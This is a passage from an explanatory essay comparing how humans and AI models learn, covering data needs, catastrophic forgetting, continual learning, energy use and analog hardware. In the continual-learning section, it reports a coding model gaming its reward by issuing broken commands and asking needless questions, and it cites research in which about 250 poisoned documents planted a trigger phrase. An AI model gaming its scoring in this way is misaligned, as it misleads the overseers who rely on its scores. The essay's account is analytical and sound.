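Patel thinks evolution's main contribution may have been good settings for learning and good loss functions, which define the goals of learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions mattered more. Such goals could be powerful and still fit easily into a genome. For instance, newborns prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces, and that one preference gives them thousands of useful examples to learn from.

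A language model in basic training has a single goal, predicting the next token, and every token counts equally. Gwern points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicts the next token better than people do, although people are far better at using language. People may need less data because they concentrate on the words that matter most. This explanation is promising, but nobody has a list of the brain's goals, so researchers can't yet build a network with the same ones and measure how much less data it would need.

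### Models trained on a child's data

The fairest test is to give a network no more data than a child gets. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a contest in which researchers train networks on up to 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13, or on only 10 million.

Most attempts to teach models language in the order a child learns it failed. Several teams gave their models simple sentences first and harder ones later, which generally didn't help. One team succeeded by having its model practise filling in missing nouns and verbs before other kinds of word. The Transmitter suggests that simple sentences may matter less than expected, because babies also hear a lot of conversation between adults. Children learn to speak at about the same rate in cultures where adults talk to them much less.

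In 2024, the contest added a section for models that learn from pictures and text together, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. Changing the training goal helped more. That year's best model, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence, and it won with both 10 million and 100 million words of training text.

Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on as much data as a person receives could at best produce incoherent text. Later that year, the contest's organisers reported that its best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words, but the tests focused on grammar and basic language understanding. None of these small models could hold a conversation or explain a new game as a 13-year-old can, so people still learn far more from the same number of words.

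In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues went further by training a network on recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of video, the team matched 600,000 images with 37,500 transcribed remarks that people had made at the time. The network turned each image and each remark into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike when a remark and an image came from the same moment, and less alike when they did not.

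The team then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the same child's recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A network trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet scored about 67%. So a general learning method, with no inborn knowledge of objects, can pick up some words from about 1% of a young child's waking hours. However, the test covered only 22 words, and the network received written transcripts, whereas the child had to find the words in a stream of sound.

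### Quick learning after training

Hinton's answer to the data gap, which he illustrated by comparing GPT-4 with a physicist, is that a trained model learns new things quickly. It does this through in-context learning, using information in its current input without changing its weights. If a prompt explains that a ◊ b means twice a plus b, the model can work out 3 ◊ 4, although it was not trained on this use of the symbol.

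Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in 2023 with Kalamang, an Indonesian language that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the internet. They gave models a grammar book, a word list and example sentences, and asked them to translate. The best model did worse than a person who had studied the same material. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

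Some networks without such broad training also learn as quickly as animals or people at narrow tasks. Newborn chicks that have seen a single object from only a few angles can recognise it from others. In 2023, Lalit Pandey and colleagues recorded what a simulated chick would see in the same surroundings and trained networks on the images. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learns to predict what will happen in a video game and uses those predictions to plan. After about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, it beat the usual human benchmark in 15, but it did very badly in some games that require long exploration.

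Gwern finds it puzzling that networks do so well in these comparisons and yet need trillions of tokens of general training. Part of the answer must be that those tokens teach a model more than any one person knows, including dozens of languages and the details of thousands of subjects. A person who has encountered 200 million words lacks nearly all of this knowledge, so the ratio of 50,000 or more compares learners with very different abilities. Frank adds that researchers often test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with a lot of help.

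In-context learning doesn't remove the gap, because a model acquires the ability only by training on trillions of tokens. But the gap matters less to someone who just wants a Kalamang translation, since a trained model needs only one book on the language. What a model learns from a prompt also disappears with the prompt, unless the developer finds a way to keep it.

### Whether the waste matters

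Patel argues that developers can be extremely wasteful with training data because a company needs to train a model only once and can then spread the cost over billions of sessions. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer.

The operation counts support this. Training a model with N weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 6N × 20 trillion operations, while a session of 2,000 tokens takes about 2N × 2,000. So training uses as much computing as 30 billion sessions. A service with a billion sessions a day would match it in a month, and after a year training would account for about 8% of all the computing. A method that needed a tenth as much text would then save less than 7% of the total.

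The argument is weaker for skills that few people need. Suppose teaching a model one skill takes 200 experts 100 hours each, at $100 an hour. That costs $2 million, or $2 a session if people use the skill a million times. If they use it only a hundred times, it costs $20,000 a session, and hiring a person would be cheaper. Patel similarly distinguishes jobs that consist of common tasks, which developers can prepare a model for, from jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day.

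Training one model for many users also helps only if the data exists or a developer can produce it. Developers can produce data in mathematics and programming because software can check the answers automatically. Medicine has no automatic way to check whether a new treatment works. If doctors have recorded only 500 cases of a disease, a model has 500 cases to learn from, however many hospitals would use it.

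## Learning after training ends

Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Brown reported. This is true during training, when copies pool their weight changes. Once a chatbot is in public use, its weights stay the same, so they don't carry what one copy picks up in a conversation to the others.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. If its training ended in January, it has no information about a software library released in March. It may also repeat a mistake that a user has corrected a hundred times. The correction can change the weights only when the developer collects feedback, trains a second version, tests it and releases it.

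### Why weights stay fixed during use

One reason is the cost of hardware. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, a chip could fetch the weights from memory once and use them for about 330 conversations. If every user's copy learned separately, each would need its own weights, and one fetch would serve only one conversation. A million users would also need a million files of 140 gigabytes each. Developers could reduce the storage by giving each user a small set of added weights. A set of 3 million takes up only 6 megabytes, but it can hold less of what the copy learns.

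Fixed weights also make testing meaningful, because people use the same model that passed the tests. The other main reason to keep weights fixed is that training a network on something new can damage what it has already learned.

### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose a network answers task A by adding two weights, w and a, and task B by adding w and b. All three weights start at zero, and the right answers are 1 for A and −1 for B. Training on A raises w and a equally, because both affect the answer equally. Training on B then lowers w and b equally.

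| Stage | w | a | b | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| After A again | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.625 |
| After B again | −0.063 | 0.875 | −0.938 | 0.81 | −1 |

Learning B ruins the answer to A, although the network could get both right with w at 0, a at 1 and b at −1. The gradient for B contains no information about A, so training on B changes every weight that affects B's error. Alternating between the tasks gradually brings the weights to values that solve both. Ordinary training gets the same benefit by mixing all kinds of text.

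Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured it in a language model with 1.3 billion weights in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught the model 1,000 quiz facts one after another, using a batch of 64 differently worded versions of each. The model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

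The loss came from changing weights that the model also used for other things, not from a lack of space. If each fact takes 100 bits, the 1,000 facts take 100,000 bits, while 1.3 billion weights can hold nearly 5 billion at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured. Even in a full model, the new facts should have displaced very little.

Developers can reduce forgetting through replay, which mixes old training material with the new. Lin and colleagues object that the amount to rehearse keeps growing. A model that learned in 100 equal instalments and rehearsed all the earlier ones each time would process 5,050 instalments instead of 100. Rehearsing only a sample of the old material takes less computation but protects less against forgetting. Developers also have to choose a mixture that preserves what the model learned in several rounds of training, including those that taught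 it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

### How brains may avoid it

The best-known theory of how brains avoid this problem is complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, while the cortex changes slowly. The hippocampus later reactivates those experiences, especially during sleep, so the cortex can learn them a little at a time, mixed with older knowledge.

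Mixing new examples with old ones can help a neural network keep what it has already learned. Researchers tested this with a network that knew facts about plants and animals. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly, it lost much of what it knew about other birds and fish. When they mixed the penguin with the earlier examples, the network learned about the penguin more slowly but kept its earlier knowledge.

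The evidence for two memory systems is strong. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he remembered much of his childhood. He also got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. The operation removed some neighbouring tissue too, but later patients with more limited damage had similar difficulties. Etter reports that neurons in the hippocampus of animals can come to represent a particular place after a single visit.

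The evidence on replay is less complete. In the 1990s, researchers found that neurons in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues electrically interrupted the bursts of activity in which much of this replay happens, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. So the bursts help with learning, but the experiment doesn't show that they protect older memories. Etter writes that the exact role of replay remains unknown. Replay also occurs in waking animals, where it may help them plan.

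The cortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues taught rats where to find different flavours of food in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout, they could learn a new flavour's place in one trial, and they still remembered it even when the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. New knowledge may enter the cortex quickly if it fits what the animal already knows.

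Brains may also protect important synapses by making them harder to change. Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called spines. Etter describes new spines as thin and unstable, while mature, mushroom-shaped ones are much more likely to last. In 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink spines that had recently grown in mice learning to balance on a turning rod, and the mice lost much of the skill. This is good evidence that particular synapses hold a skill, but not that stabilising those synapses prevents later learning from overwriting the skill.

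The same idea helps in the two-task example. If w changes only a tenth as easily as b while the network learns B, w falls to 0.36 instead of −0.25, and the answer to A is 0.86 instead of 0.25. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for artificial networks, estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and resists changes to them.

People forget too, sometimes on a large scale. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees were no better than other French speakers at recognising Korean sentences. Later research found that Korean adoptees in the Netherlands could relearn Korean sounds unusually quickly, so some trace of the language had survived. But people don't normally lose most of their general knowledge by learning 1,000 quiz answers, as the language model did.

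### What deployed systems do instead

Companies have found several ways to give a model new information without changing its weights. The table compares them with retraining.

| Method | What it keeps | How soon it helps | Which copies benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | the text of the current session | at once | the one running that session |
| Memory files | notes from earlier sessions | as soon as a copy reads them | any copy with access to the file |
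| Retrieval | documents in a searchable store | once someone adds them | any copy with access to the store |
| Retraining | changes to the weights | usually weeks or months; hours in the fastest products | every copy of the new version |

A model can learn from examples in its context, but the context has a limited length, and the computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of that length. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that Anthropic's Claude writes summaries for itself during long sessions. These summaries save space but may omit details that matter later.

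Memory files carry information from one session to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares Claude's stored notes to the tattoos in the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and leaves himself clues. The notes may record that a user prefers short answers, but they do not make Claude better at writing them. However, a user can read, correct and delete the notes, while nobody can reliably remove one lesson from a network's weights.

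Retrieval works in a similar way, except that a program searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. If the search misses the right document, the model has to answer without it.

Hinton's statement fits shared files quite well. If one copy of a model discovers that a company's server rejects requests without a version number and records this in a shared file, a thousand other copies can use the fact seconds later. OpenAI is reportedly building such a system, called Athena, in which agents record rules about a business's data for other agents to reuse, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. But a shared note doesn't change the model's weights, so each copy has to read it again in every session where it is needed.

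Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives the cost of repeated reading as a reason to put frequently used information into the weights. By the earlier operation counts, one training pass over a text takes as much computing as reading it three times. Lin and colleagues trained on 64 versions of each fact, which is equivalent to about 192 readings. On those figures, a note takes less computing than training if the model needs the fact ten times, but more if it needs the fact a million times. Operators can also save and reuse the intermediate results of reading a text, so a note keeps its advantage for more uses.

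### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has cut the retraining cycle to hours for its Tab model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Cursor reported that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

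In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar process for Composer, the company's model for writing and editing code. The company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' reactions into scores and uses the scores to adjust all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with real users, the training raised the share of edits that people kept by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

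This comes closer to Hinton's description than any shared file does, because every copy gets the new weights. But the scores are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. A habit that pleases thousands of users can spread this way, but one programmer's correction has almost no effect on its own. Between updates, the weights stay fixed, as in any other product.

### Methods that change the weights

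Researchers have been looking for ways to make smaller and more frequent updates safe. Lin and colleagues gave their model a pool of a million memory slots, each holding 1,024 adjustable numbers. For each token, the model consults only about a hundred slots. The researchers allowed each new fact to change just 500 slots, chosen with the score

share of current lookups × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)],

where N is a number of batches of ordinary text and n is how many of those batches also used the slot. They set N at 1,000. If all 1,000 batches used a slot, the logarithm is zero and the slot is protected. If only nine did, it is about 4.6. In the two-task example, this would mean leaving the shared weight w alone and changing only b, which could learn B without affecting A.

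With this method, the model's score on general questions fell by 11% instead of 89%, and it learned the new facts at least as well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such slots to existing language models and also found little forgetting, whereas changing all the weights severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

A third test was less encouraging. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights for a medical exam. Changing only selected slots kept two measures of the model's earlier abilities within about one point of their original values, but raised its exam score by only 2.5 percentage points. LoRA and full training raised the score more but caused more forgetting, so on some tasks the method limits forgetting by learning less.

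Self-distillation makes a lasting change to a model so that it can do without an example what it can already do with one in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student, but gives only the teacher an expert's demonstration. The student then learns from the teacher's feedback on its own answers, as in the tutoring method Alibaba used for Qwen3. Because the teacher is the same model with extra information, its feedback stays close to the student's usual way of writing and requires smaller changes than copying the expert's words would.

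Shenfeld and colleagues report that models trained with self-distillation do better on new tasks and forget much less than models trained on demonstrations in the ordinary way. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar benefit in programming. Training on the student's own attempts preserved other abilities better than training on answers the teacher had written, and the model also learned more. The method depends on a capable teacher, though, so a model that cannot use a demonstration in its prompt will learn little this way.

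*Nested Learning* (2025) instead proposes a network whose parts change at different rates. Fast parts can absorb recent information while slow ones preserve older knowledge, much as the hippocampus and cortex are thought to do. The paper reports that its network, Hope, is better at continual learning and at using long texts. It also treats forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity, so a network of fixed size that learned forever would have to lose something, though different update rates could influence what it lost.

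Networks can also change some of their weights while processing input. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes networks in which slow, trained weights control a second set of fast weights, which change with each input and act as short-term memory. This is close to the temporary change in synapses in Hinton's "cucumber" example. Hinton himself worked on fast weights in the 1980s.

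In the simplest version, the network stores a value v under a label k, which is a list of numbers, by adding v × k to the fast weights. Storing 5 under (1, 0) gives the weights (5, 0), and looking up (1, 0) returns 5. If the network then stores 3 under the overlapping label (0.6, 0.8), the weights become (6.8, 2.4), and looking up (1, 0) returns 6.8 instead of 5. Stored values can therefore interfere with each other even in a memory that lasts for one session. Newer versions correct for this by subtracting what is already stored under a label.

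Training at test time goes further by running ordinary gradient updates on the text the model is reading. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tested this with models of 3 billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, their method predicted words about as well as a standard model that has access to every earlier token, and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at finding one detail in a long text, because it had compressed the text instead of keeping all of it. The weight changes apply only to the text being read, so they don't accumulate or reach other copies of the model.

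*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports a more surprising result. A model with 27 billion weights investigated its own mistakes and edited the responsible weights directly, without computing gradients. It became significantly better at problems it had not seen, and the paper reports that this ability emerges as models get larger. Each session began from the original weights, so the experiment does not show that such improvements can accumulate over months of use.

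### Why products have not followed

Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use as a brain does. No leading lab appears to have done so as of early December 2026. Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2, and Basenor took this as a sign of continuous learning in *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, but ordinary retraining can also produce weekly releases. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 start-ups working on some form of continual learning, though it also uses that term for systems that only revise their notes or instructions.

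Privacy is one obstacle. If a model learned from a patient's medical history, it might repeat details to a stranger, and the company could not delete them the way it would delete a file. Separate weights for each patient would prevent this, but then no other copy would benefit from what the model had learned.

Users could also teach the model bad behaviour, on purpose or by accident. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish whenever they saw a chosen phrase. A product that learned from millions of strangers would give attackers many chances to insert such material. Harmless users could affect the model too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes security professionals who might often object, with good reason, when CodeBot refuses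 a request. If training rewards satisfied users, the model may gradually learn to give in to anyone who objects.

Composer learned unwanted behaviours from its scoring system. Jackson and colleagues had been discarding attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a low score. Later it began asking unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the scoring, but they were watching one product with a fairly clear measure of success. The developer of a general chatbot would have many more behaviours to watch.

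Every change to the weights also makes earlier tests less reliable. A company that updates them every five hours will release about 33 new versions during a week-long safety evaluation. Automatic tests can run on each version, as Cursor's do, but they catch only the problems they were designed to find. Forgetting can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, because the weights that produce those refusals also store its other abilities.

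TheZvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel's prediction that solving continual learning could lead to an "intelligence explosion" even without better algorithms, because a model could combine what all its copies learned at work. Hinton's sentence would then be true of models in use as well as in training. Combining those lessons would also bring back the conflict between tasks A and B. If one office writes dates with the day first and another with the month first, averaging the lessons from both may leave the model unreliable with both formats, while a separate note for each office would work immediately.

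## Energy, and what analog hardware would give up

Copying and averaging need digital hardware, which Hinton concedes uses much more power than a brain. Training uses vastly more energy than a brain does, but producing a single answer can use about as much energy as a brain would, or even less.

### Raising a brain and training a model

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, that comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), which an average American household uses in about four months.

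The research group Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used 310,000 MWh to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The estimate starts from 246 million chip-hours. Each chip can draw up to 700 watts and averages about three-quarters of that during training. Epoch AI then multiplies the chips' energy use by 2.03 to include other computing hardware and by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because it relies largely on vague public statements from xAI.

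On these figures, training Grok 4 took as much energy as 88,000 brains use in 20 years. But this covers only the final training run. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that at three developers, including OpenAI, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, so newer models have probably taken more energy.

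The 3.5 MWh figure covers only the brain. A whole person uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 MWh in 20 years, and in rich countries growing, transporting and cooking food takes several times as much energy as the food contains. But much of a person's energy goes to moving, keeping warm and staying alive, which a language model doesn't have to do. Counting whole bodies but not food production, training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 18,000 people use in their first 20 years.

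Training uses energy once for all copies of a model, whereas each person uses energy to grow up. Training Grok 4 took about as much energy as raising 18,000 people. But people work for about 40 years after growing up, and developers often replace a leading model after a year or so. To match people on training energy per year of work, the model would need about 700,000 copies, or a fifth as many if they worked around the clock. In the earlier calculation, 700,000 was the most copies that one training cluster could run.

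### Energy for each answer

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses for a task. Its typical values, in watt-hours (Wh), include servers and cooling but exclude training, spare machines and hardware manufacture.

| Task | Energy | Time a brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
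| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's coding agents for a day | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days |

The first figure is the most reliable. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical text prompt to its Gemini app in 2025, including the energy used by spare machines. The company got 0.10 Wh when it counted only the active AI chips, in a sample that favoured its most efficient data centres. Five independent estimates for standard chatbots lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Ostrovsky gives about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

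The figures for agents are much less reliable. They come from two people's usage logs and depend on how much energy a model uses to reread saved text, which no company discloses.

Someone typing a 300-word reply at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, and their brain uses 2.5 Wh in that time. The chatbot uses 0.34 Wh per reply, about a seventh as much. But a chatbot service uses far more energy in a year than any person does. A billion replies a day need about 14 megawatts, enough to power 700,000 brains. Those 700,000 people would each have to write more than 1,400 replies a day to match the service's output.

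Agents could reverse this result. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked a chatbot 20 short questions and gave agents ten tasks every day, the average power use would be 63 gigawatts, compared with 20 gigawatts for those people's brains.

AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, allows a comparison on harder problems. It has 15 problems and lasts three hours, during which a contestant's brain uses 60 Wh. A typical contestant solves about five problems, so each correct answer takes about 12 Wh. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) found that open models scoring above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. This counts only the graphics chips, and the rest of the server could add 70 to 80%. The most efficient models therefore use less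 energy per correct answer than a typical contestant's brain, and the least efficient use several times more.

Energy per word also depends on how busy the hardware is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a model with 27 billion weights on one server. The server drew about 1,400 watts and produced about 48 tokens a second when it worked on one mathematics problem at a time. It drew roughly the same power when it answered many users at once, but produced 1,494 tokens a second. Assuming four tokens to three words, energy use fell from about 40 joules per word to about 1.2.

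*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired hardware, estimates that a person's brain uses 6 joules per spoken word. The same model on the same server can therefore use nearly seven times as much energy as a brain or a fifth as much. Luo and colleagues also gave the model 50 programming tasks, one at a time. It used about 830 Wh per task, over five times Bahi's typical value, partly because the server kept drawing power while the agent ran tests and other tools.

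Only a very rough comparison is possible for a task that people had failed to finish. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Writing them would have used about 250 MWh, based on one estimate in Bahi's database of 1,950 Wh per million tokens written. This excludes the energy used to process the text the agents read. A human body would take nearly 300 years to use 250 MWh. Mathematicians may well have spent more than 300 working years on the problem, though there is no count.

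### Altman's comparison with raising a human

In February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about AI's energy use. He replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He said this training takes 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He argued that a fair comparison would be between the energy a trained model and a person use to answer the same question, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

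*Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the comparison. Afifi-Sabet (2026) observed in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* that Altman’s remark equates human intelligence with machine intelligence.

Altman's narrower claim about answering a question is plausible for short answers from a busy server. His comparison with childhood is much weaker. A company can save energy by cancelling a training run, but children need food whether or not they are going to answer questions. Altman's point about evolution applies to AI too, because the people he mentioned also produced the knowledge and writing that models learn from. By the sums above, raising one person takes far less energy than training one leading model, so the comparison favours AI only if the training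 energy is spread across many copies.

### Falling prices and energy

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

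Energy use may not have fallen as fast as prices, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for training Grok 4 would have cost $31 million, about 6% of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole run. Most of the money went on chips. A company can also cut its price by accepting a smaller profit or a loss, which saves no energy. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because its developer can charge extra until rivals catch up.

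*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year, and attributed it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Better algorithms alone accounted for roughly a threefold improvement each year. They probably do save energy, because they typically need fewer operations.

According to a direct measurement by Google that Bahi cites, a typical Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The comparison doesn't control for the quality or length of answers, so it can't show how much less energy the same work needed. Total energy use is still rising, because developers train larger models and more people use them.

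### Where a digital chip's energy goes

A digital chip represents a 1 by charging a tiny wire and a 0 by discharging it. Each cycle of charging and discharging turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacity to hold charge and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter, but noise would then flip more bits, and digital hardware can tolerate very few such errors. Dillavou and Mishra (2025), in *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, note that one transistor failing on 1% of its operations could disable a whole computer. Brains work with much less reliable parts, and many synapses often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives.

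The other large use of energy is moving weights. Nvidia's H100, the chip used to train Grok 4, has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only about 50 megabytes of shared fast memory close to its arithmetic circuits. Reading a bit from such a chip's main memory takes roughly 4 trillionths of a joule, so reading all the weights of the earlier 70-billion-weight model once takes about 4.5 joules. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.1 joules. If the chip serves 330 conversations at once, each token's share of the reading energy falls to about 0.014 joules.

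A brain can't share its synapses among hundreds of conversations, but each synapse both stores and applies its own strength, so the brain doesn't need to fetch strengths from elsewhere. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the review perform fewer arithmetic operations per joule than the lower figure, although some using low-precision numbers match or exceed it. The comparison is crude because a synapse does more than multiply.

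The difference in memory is larger. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, 100 trillion synapses hold 59 terabytes, about 200 times the memory of the largest chip in the review. Olin-Ammentorp concludes that brain-inspired engineering should focus on cheap memory built into the computing circuits and on learning during use, since industry is already making multiplication more efficient.

### Multiplying with currents

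An analog array stores its weights as conductances in a grid. Input voltages arrive along the rows, and currents add up along the columns. Suppose a column has conductances of 30 and 50 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Multiplying each conductance by its voltage gives currents of 6 and 5 microamps, which add up to 11 microamps. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications at once without moving any weights.

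Flaws in individual components can spoil this result. A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight as the difference between two conductances. If these are 50 and 48, the weight is 2. But if the first is 5% too high and the second 5% too low, the weight becomes 52.5 − 45.6, or 6.9. Many designs also convert the currents back into digital numbers between layers, and the converters can use much of the energy the array saves.

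Learning on the chip itself can compensate for such flaws, but the learned settings are then specific to that chip. Suppose a weight should be 1.0, and one chip's component makes every setting 10% too strong. Training will settle on a setting of 0.91. On a second chip, whose component is 10% too weak, the same setting gives a weight of 0.82.

### Loading weights from outside

Engineers can measure these flaws and correct for them. If the second chip's component is 10% too weak, they can set it to 1.11 to get a weight of 1.0. In practice, a program can set a component, read it back and adjust it until it is close enough.

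In 2022 Weier Wan and colleagues described NeuRRAM, a chip with 3 million memory components that ran networks trained on digital computers. It classified 85.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, about as well as software using 4-bit weights.

In 2023, a team at IBM led by Stefano Ambrogio ran a speech-recognition network on five chips, with its 45 million weights spread over about 140 million components. The network got 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the original software. A chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, which is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, although other hardware still did some of the work between layers.

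Language models are harder to run on analog hardware because they have far more weights and layers in which errors can build up. Developers can prepare a model by adding random errors during training, so it learns to rely less on exact values. In 2025 Julian Büchel and colleagues used this approach on models with up to about 4 billion weights. In simulations of analog hardware, the models did about as well as versions that use 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals on digital chips.

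These chips keep most of the benefit of copying, because a developer can train a model once and load it onto any number of them. The copies will differ slightly, though, and the settings of some components drift over time, so the operator may have to correct or reload them.

### A circuit that trains itself

Other researchers have built analog networks that learn without any digital processor. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 32 adjustable elements joined at 16 points. Each element is a transistor whose conductance depends on the charge in a capacitor. The inputs set some voltages, the rest settle by themselves, and the difference between two of them is the answer.

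To train the network, the researchers built two identical copies of it and pushed the output of one towards the right answer. Each element then compared its voltages in the two copies and adjusted its own conductance. This method is closely related to equilibrium propagation.

The network learned to sort points on a plane into two classes using 1 to 64 examples, some mislabelled. Dillavou and colleagues were looking for double descent, a pattern known from large digital networks. As a network grows relative to its training data, its error on new examples rises to a peak and then falls. This helps to explain why huge models don't simply memorise their training text.

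Double descent did not appear with the standard method, because the difference between the twins shrank as the answers improved, until flaws in the components hid it. Double descent did appear when the researchers kept the difference roughly constant and made smaller corrections by applying it for a shorter time. So an analog network can share an important property of digital ones despite its flaws. But this network was tiny, and digital networks with only seven or eight adjustable weights behaved in much the same way.

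Dillavou and Mishra also simulated a similar network with 44 elements that learned to reach a goal on a grid of nine squares. It found an optimal strategy in eight of ten runs. The simulation left out the component flaws that made the real circuit hard to train.

### How much copying survives

Hardware forms a range between mortal and immortal computation, although Hinton's distinction suggests a strict choice. Digital chips can run exact copies of a trained network, and calibrated analog chips can run approximate ones. To copy what a self-trained circuit has learned, engineers would have to measure every element or use distillation to train a new circuit on its outputs.

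*Hinton*, a 2023 LessWrong post about Hinton's proposal for analog hardware, suggests scanning a trained device, loading the imperfect result into a new one and then using distillation to correct it. The new device would start with roughly the right weights, so it should need much less teaching than one that started from random settings. Nobody has shown this with a large network.

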